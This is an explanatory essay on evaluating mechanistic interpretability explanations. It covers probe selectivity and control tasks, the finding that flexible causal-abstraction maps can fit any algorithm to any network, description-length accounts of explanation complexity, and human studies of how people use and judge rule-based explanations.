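So far, most of the progress concerns random networks. ARC reports a method for multilayer networks with random weights. It starts from simple statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and calculates approximate statistics for each layer in turn. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC says the method is more efficient than sampling on average. But random networks have little structure to explain. *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks where only the last layer is trained.

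The *Mike's-Eye View* also suggests a way to describe the structure of trained networks. AlphaZero, a program that learnt board games by playing against itself, has a very short description consisting of the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed. But that description takes an enormous amount of computation to use. The overview proposes supplying a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind, and the overview says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign for the whole approach.

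## How complex may the translation between a model and its explanation be?

An explanation refers to things such as apologies or nested brackets, but a network contains only numbers. To test the explanation, researchers need a translation that specifies which numbers represent each thing. If the translation is powerful enough, it can compute the answer itself, and the network will seem to contain whatever the researchers were looking for.

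### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. To find out whether a reward model represents sarcasm, a developer could record its activations on 10,000 answers, ask people to label each answer as sarcastic or not, and train a probe to predict the labels. If the probe is right on 95% of new answers, the developer might conclude that the model represents sarcasm.

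But a probe with many layers might instead recover the words from the activations and detect the sarcasm itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs, if it computes with exact arithmetic. In principle, an unlimited probe could therefore read any property of the text from the activations of even an untrained network. A weak probe avoids this problem, but it may miss a property that the network stores in a complicated form.

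### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their method can be applied to part-of-speech tagging, where a probe has to identify each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might always count as an adverb, for example. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. The measure is

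selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 96% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a deeper probe scores 97% and 92%. Their selectivities are 26 and 5 percentage points. The deeper probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but that accuracy is weaker evidence about the network because the probe is so good at memorising.

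Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Linear probes tagged parts of speech about as accurately as multilayer ones and were more selective. Multilayer probes were better at predicting which words are grammatically linked. Some ways of restraining multilayer probes made them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way, often did not. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but those on the second were much more selective, which cast doubt on comparing the layers by accuracy alone.

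This method assumes that the activations don't help with the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its probe is a learned prompt, and the language model itself supplies the label. The probe was 94% accurate on real tagging and 74% accurate on the control task. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. This may be because memorising labels requires recognising words, which some activations make easier than others.

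Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original version, with one random label per word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

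### Description length and accuracy–complexity frontiers

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One of their codes, the prequential code, uses the probe as the learner, so a property that the probe learns from few examples has a short code.

For example, probes on two reward models might both reach 95% accuracy at detecting sarcasm, one after guessing the first 500 of 10,000 labels and the other after guessing the first 8,000. Their code lengths would be about 3,200 and 8,600 bits, despite the same final accuracy. Voita and Titov found that control tasks had much longer codes than real tasks, even when a probe was about equally accurate on both. Code lengths also depended less on the probe's settings than accuracy did.

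Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, also in 2020, suggested training probes of many different complexities and plotting the frontier

a(c) = the highest accuracy of any probe with complexity at most c

The area under this curve gives the network a single score. Pimentel and colleagues' measures of complexity included the approximate rank of a linear probe's weights and a probe's ability to fit shuffled labels. On simple tasks, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, surprisingly seemed to encode more grammar than BERT, whose vectors depend on the context. When the probe had to work out the full grammatical structure of a sentence, representations that use context scored much higher. The researchers concluded that tasks such as part-of-speech tagging were too easy to be good tests.

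The area still depends on which complexities the researcher includes. Suppose a rank-one probe reaches 90% accuracy on one network and a rank-50 probe reaches 92%, while on another network the same two ranks reach 70% and 97%. The first network has the larger area if the plot covers only low ranks, but the second may have the larger area if it covers high ones. Sutter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on probes had never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

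### Causal abstraction

Even a very selective probe shows only that the activations contain information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change the state.

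Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm by making matching changes to both. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the answer is "Mary". One possible algorithm first computes a variable v, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and then outputs the other person's name. The test needs a second sentence, called the source, in which the giver is the first person mentioned:

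1. Run the algorithm on the source and record v.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but replace v with the recorded value. The algorithm now answers "John".
3. Run the network on the original sentence, but replace the activations thought to hold v with those from the source.
4. Check whether the network also answers "John".

Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

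A variable such as v may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(chosen coordinates from the source, other coordinates from the original)

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust φ so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both being matching pairs. They couldn't align the expected algorithm with groups of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the activations.

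### Aligning any algorithm with any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- every layer produces different activations for different inputs
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
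- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one spare neuron per layer
- the network solves the task correctly.

The proof constructs φ as a kind of lookup table. In effect, every input has a serial number, and φ rewrites the activations so that this number can be read from any single coordinate. If the original input is number 4 and the source is number 17, after a swap one coordinate encodes 17 and the others encode 4. No ordinary input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activations not already in use, including some that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The swap then succeeds because of how the researcher chose φ, regardless of what the network normally computes.

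Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge exceptions. Some layers can map different inputs to the same output, for example, and some language models may be unable to produce every word in their vocabulary. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map from limited data.

### Maps for untrained networks

To see what gradient descent finds in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with reversible neural networks on the names task, using four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learnt the task. Yet the reversible networks reached perfect swap accuracy on all four while the models still had their random initial weights.

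An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, even though the largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on five other training runs of this model, the non-linear search failed on one that had learnt the task, possibly because they hadn't tuned the search enough.

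In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to do the same task, each with a different known algorithm. The input is three pairs of vectors, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and combines the results with "or". The other checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and combines the results with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer.

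The training made each network encode its algorithm's variables in the second layer. With rotations, the correct algorithm had seemingly perfect swap accuracy in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm did almost as well as the correct one in both networks, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm a network had learnt.

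### Restricting the map to linear functions

One answer is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store variables in linear directions or subspaces, so that they can be recovered from weighted sums of activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites work that relies on this assumption for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. It also notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one, and smaller networks do use non-linear representations. For example, some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store a symbol's position in a vector's size and its identity in the vector's direction.

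Linear maps can also link things that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that writes "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

Suppose the new neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Another direction controls the verb. It is −1 for both words because they are singular, and a positive value would produce "are". The activations are then (−3, −1) for "man" and (3, −1) for "woman". A rotation can make the sum of the two values a single coordinate, up to a constant factor. This sum is −4 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Replacing the sum for "man" with the sum for "woman", while keeping the difference between the two values fixed, changes (−3, −1) to (0, 2). The model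 now writes "are" after "the man". It looks as if the model chooses the verb by gender, although it never uses the new neuron.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a reward model, a map could link an unused politeness direction to a direction that tracks length. A developer might then conclude that politeness raises the score.

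### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A lookup table doesn't help with inputs it doesn't contain. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, they found no successful map for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfectly accurate, and the rotation was reasonably accurate. This is good evidence that the untrained model's earlier success depended on memorised names.

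Requiring generalisation assumes that a network encodes a variable the same way for new inputs as for old ones. This requirement allows non-linear representations, but the result depends on how different the new inputs are. In the experiment with three pairs of vectors, the researchers also tested the maps on unseen examples, and the wrong algorithm still passed. Those examples were random vectors like the ones in training, so a map that had learnt to compute the wrong algorithm's variables could also do so for new vectors. The gender map would also work on new nouns if the neuron recorded their gender. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), which studies causal models more generally, makes the related point that how well an abstraction generalises depends on the environment in which it was learnt.

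### Charging for the map

The remaining reply is to count the map as part of the explanation, so that the total length is

L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(network's behaviour | algorithm, map)

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also use a two-part code and look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit. They require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that component does. If this reconstruction relies on a map made for one network, a reader can't use the explanation without the map, so the map's bits should count toward the explanation's length. Leaving them out makes the explanation look shorter than it is, as leaving out the dictionary does for a sparse autoencoder.

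The map can take far longer to describe than the algorithm, which for the names task takes a few lines. The largest Pythia model in the experiments has 1,024 activations per token at each layer, and Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates. Specifying which 512-dimensional part of the space to swap takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 8 bits each. They trained each map on a million swaps, each with two possible answers, so listing all the answers would take at most a million bits. By this count, even a linear map takes more bits to specify than the answers it helps to predict.

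Parameter counts can greatly overstate the complexity of a map, as they can for a network, so a prequential code would be a fairer measure. The map for the smallest untrained model would probably have had a long prequential code, judging roughly from its training curve. The loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then fell suddenly, but the map had already trained on all million swaps once by step 4,000.

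Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became sufficient as the largest model learnt the task. Eight-layer maps worked from the start, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. An accuracy–complexity frontier would show this change, but the strongest map's accuracy alone would not. Penalising complexity permits non-linear representations, but assumes that relatively short maps in the chosen code can read the variables a network uses. If a network stores a variable in a complicated way, a wrong algorithm with a simpler map could have a shorter total length than the correct one.

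The length of the shortest program that computes the map would be a poor measure of the map's complexity. A short program could build the proof's lookup table by going through the inputs, running the algorithm on each swap and searching for unused activations that give the same answer. Given the network and the algorithm, this program adds only a small, roughly fixed number of bits, whichever algorithm it is, although it might take impossibly long to run. A useful measure therefore needs a limit on computing time or on the kinds of map allowed.

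Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity, and recommend deciding case by case. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its metric can't exclude maps made complex enough to pass, and leaves parsimony to future work. It suggests three partial safeguards: assigning each variable in the explanation a separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once to reveal interactions that single changes would miss.

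## Are shorter explanations easier for people to understand and use?

The number of bits in a translation doesn't show whether a person can understand it. One word is enough to describe an "apology" feature to someone who knows what an apology is. A feature that responds to legal jargon, full stops and some French verbs may take a paragraph to describe, even if both features take the same number of bits to store.

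### Representation and interpretation complexity

Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide the length of an explanation into two costs:

total length = representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and the wiring between them. It depends only on the network and how the researcher divides it up, so a program can calculate it and try to reduce it. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to people's concepts, so it varies from reader to reader. The sum of the two is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation, because the parts, the wiring and their relation to people's concepts are enough to reconstruct the explanation.

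The parsimony criterion follows directly. A more compressed description of the network gives an explanation that is no longer overall if and only if

bits saved on parts and wiring ≥ bits added to relate the new parts to human concepts

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a small classifier that reads 64 features and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. Written as a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A second version, which passes 32 of the features through four intermediate numbers used for both the animal and colour scores, takes 1,824 bits. If the colour scores don't need the intermediate numbers, the researcher can cut that link, removing eight weights and one connection and reducing the total to 1,744 bits. Compression helps here because it separates the animals from the colours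 and shouldn't make the parts harder to interpret.

The classifier has an even shorter description. All its steps are weighted sums, so the two steps that lead to the animal scores can merge into one. This replaces 136 weights with 64 and removes one part and one connection, which saves another 608 bits. But if the four intermediate numbers stood for traits people recognise, such as feathers and hooves, the merged version would no longer contain those traits, and a reader would have to make sense of long weighted sums instead. The interpretation figures in this table are invented.

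| Version | Parts and wiring | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour scores use the intermediate numbers | 1,824 bits | 300 bits | 2,124 bits |
| Link cut | 1,744 bits | 300 bits | 2,044 bits |
| Steps merged | 1,136 bits | 1,100 bits | 2,236 bits |

Merging the steps gives the shortest description of the network but the longest explanation.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) repeats an example from Randall Munroe. Directions to take every left turn, except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents, might be the shortest available, but few drivers could follow them.

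Dividing a network into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds connections between them. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be split into parts that each have only a few inputs, and that the number of parts grows polynomially, which could still mean billions of parts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any of them matches a human concept.

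### Explanatory optimism

Researchers have mostly worked on reducing representation complexity, hoping that interpretation complexity will fall with it. This hope depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. A weak version limits the claim to most of a network's important behaviour and to explanations below some level of complexity. The argument for explanatory optimism is that networks generalise by using regularities in the world, and many human concepts describe the same regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false.

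The formal results of Gauderis and colleagues do not depend on shorter explanations being easier for people to understand or use. The upper bound and the parsimony criterion concern code lengths, and they hold even for a network that nobody could understand.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression never makes an explanation longer overall if the code ensures that a shorter description of the network never has a higher interpretation complexity. The proof is immediate, because compression then shortens the description without raising its interpretation complexity. Such a code is hard to find, since its designer has to know which parts people find easy to interpret. A designer could give short codes to sparse or hierarchical descriptions on the assumption that people find them easier, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being correct. Gauderis and colleagues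 acknowledge that the code in the classifier example doesn't meet the proof's condition.

Gauderis and colleagues add that if explanatory optimism fails for some network, a search with such a code will reveal this by finding no shorter description. But a search can also fail because its algorithm is poor, as often happens with circuits. They cite earlier interpretability work to support the link between compression and understanding, but they ran no tests with people.

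### Simplicity and other virtues

A short explanation can also be worse in other ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose an Explanatory Virtues Framework for choosing between explanations, based on several traditions in the philosophy of science. It includes the three measures of simplicity described earlier, which they call parsimony (the number of entities), conciseness (the number of bits) and complexity (the length of the shortest program). They give only partial credit for parsimony in their scoring guide. Counting entities has the same weakness as counting the items in a rubric.

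The other virtues include

- accuracy, the probability that the explanation gives to the observations it was built on
- precision, how narrowly it limits what could be observed ("each extra word adds 0.005 points" is more precise than "longer answers score higher")
- fruitfulness, the probability it gives to new observations
- co-explanation, how much better it predicts several observations together than one at a time
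- lawfulness, whether it uses general principles about neural networks
- being hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity.

Co-explanation can be measured in bits. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a reward model is equally likely to always favour the longer answer or always favour the shorter one. The longer answer then has a probability of 1/2 of winning any one comparison, and also of winning ten in a row. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of winning all ten would be 1/1,024. The explanation makes that outcome 512 times as likely, so its co-explanation is log₂(512), or 9 bits.

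An explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log P(observations | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is the explanation's length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the two-part code length with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit can improve by the standard of minimum description length, although a completely different explanation might still have a shorter total.

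Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. For example, a complete record of a network's calculations on one input is accurate, precise and testable, but it doesn't compress those calculations or predict anything new.

They use the framework to assess four methods. The simplest method groups similar inputs and uses a typical member of each group to predict the model's behaviour on the others. Its predictions are testable, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. Sparse autoencoders may give explanations that are easy to vary, because changing some features hardly affects the model's output. Work on circuits tests causes directly, but usually treats each behaviour separately and offers few general laws. They rate compact proofs highest, because these measure accuracy and simplicity together.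 These assessments are the two researchers' own judgements.

None of the virtues measures whether a person can use an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue elsewhere that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purpose. A developer who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than one who has to guarantee its behaviour. Only experiments with people can show which explanations they can use.

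### New concepts slow people more than extra lines

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied how people use sets of if–then rules. The rules predicted which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long breaks. Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation followed from them, or worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation.

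The researchers varied the rules in several ways and measured how long people took to answer correctly. The table shows the estimated change in seconds.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
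| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant for both food and medicine. The effects of length were significant for only one of the two, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had also reported that extra lines and new concepts slowed people much more than repetition did.

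In the experiments, people were faster when the rules spelled conditions out than when they used named concepts. This is a problem for description length as a measure of how easy an explanation is to use, because naming a repeated expression is a standard way to shorten a description. For example, a five-word condition that appears four times takes 20 words to write out, but only ten if the writer defines a one-word name for it and then uses the name.

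New concepts may not always be a burden. In this experiment, each name appeared only twice in a set of rules, and every question involved a different alien, so participants couldn't get used to the concepts. Someone who meets the same feature in hundreds of explanations has to learn it only once. Lage and colleagues also suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, which a better layout might fix.

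Neither length nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they probably handled the difficulty by taking longer. The type of question had more effect on accuracy, with people doing worse when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they made a simple prediction. Researchers often want a mechanistic explanation of a network so they can work out the effect of changing it.

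Lage and colleagues also summarise studies that used more realistic systems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted the output of a house-price model less accurately when its explanation was longer. In a study of medical recommendations by Bussone and colleagues, very detailed explanations led people to rely on the system too much. Giving a short explanation or none avoided this but reduced trust. However, Kulesza and colleagues found that people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how a recommendation system worked. A short explanation can make a model easier to predict in ordinary cases but leave out what someone needs to know in an unusual case.

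### Longer rules can seem more plausible

Being able to apply an explanation is different from finding it convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules that a computer had learnt from data and asked which rule in each pair they found more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the longer one listed four properties of its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

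The study collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules. For mushrooms, people tended to prefer the longer rule. The rank correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any of the four topics.

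Some participants may have misread "and". "Friends and colleagues", for instance, usually includes friends who aren't colleagues, but a rule with two conditions applies only when both are true. When Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions to screen out people who misread it, the correlation for cities disappeared and the one for mushrooms fell to 0.28. The extra questions also excluded many more people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

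A related error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of claims to be more likely than one of those claims alone. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of participants thought that a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily the same mistake, because an extra condition restricts the cases a rule covers and can make it more reliable. But a mechanistic explanation usually combines several claims. "These units count words, and this connection raises the score" can't be more probable than "these units count words", even if the longer explanation is more convincing.

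In another experiment, people saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. Their preferences correlated with the success rate (0.24) but not with the number of films. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). That difference means almost nothing because the longer rule covered so few films. Researchers who choose explanations by how convincing they seem could similarly favour narrow ones that happen to fit a few examples.

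Background knowledge also matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject (employment contracts) but harder when they didn't (contact lenses). In older work, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because the rules were too short, and preferred explanations that weighed all the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

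These experiments used rules written in ordinary words and often tested people with no special training. Circuits and sparse autoencoder features are less familiar, and their readers are usually researchers, so the effects may differ in size. The distinction between using an explanation and believing it probably still applies, because it doesn't depend on the format.

### Does most of a network have a short human description?

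Several successful explanations support explanatory optimism, such as those of the largest-of-four models and the circuit that counts nested brackets. But people chose these tasks partly because they already knew simple ways to do them, so the tasks are a poor sample of what a large network does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks also memorise answers, use collections of unreliable shortcuts and rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. A list of unrelated exceptions has no short description in any language. The reward models that memorised judges' unusual choices may contain many such lists.

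The two views can both be right at different levels of precision. Suppose the sentence "it rewards length and politeness" explains 70% of the variation in a reward model's scores, but explaining the next 25% takes a whole book. An optimist could then be right about explaining 70% of the variation, and a pessimist about explaining 95%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point when they argue that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and by some chosen measure of precision.

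The weak version of explanatory optimism is hard to refute because its defenders can call any behaviour that resists explanation unimportant or too complex to count. The present evidence supports the more limited claim that some behaviours of some networks have short explanations that people can use. Failure to find such explanations for the rest is only weak evidence that none exist, and people may learn new concepts that make a long explanation shorter.

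A fair test would set in advance the behaviours to be explained, the required precision and the maximum length of the explanation. People who hadn't helped write the explanation would then use it to predict the network's output on new inputs and after changes to its weights. A control group would make the same predictions from examples of the network's behaviour alone.
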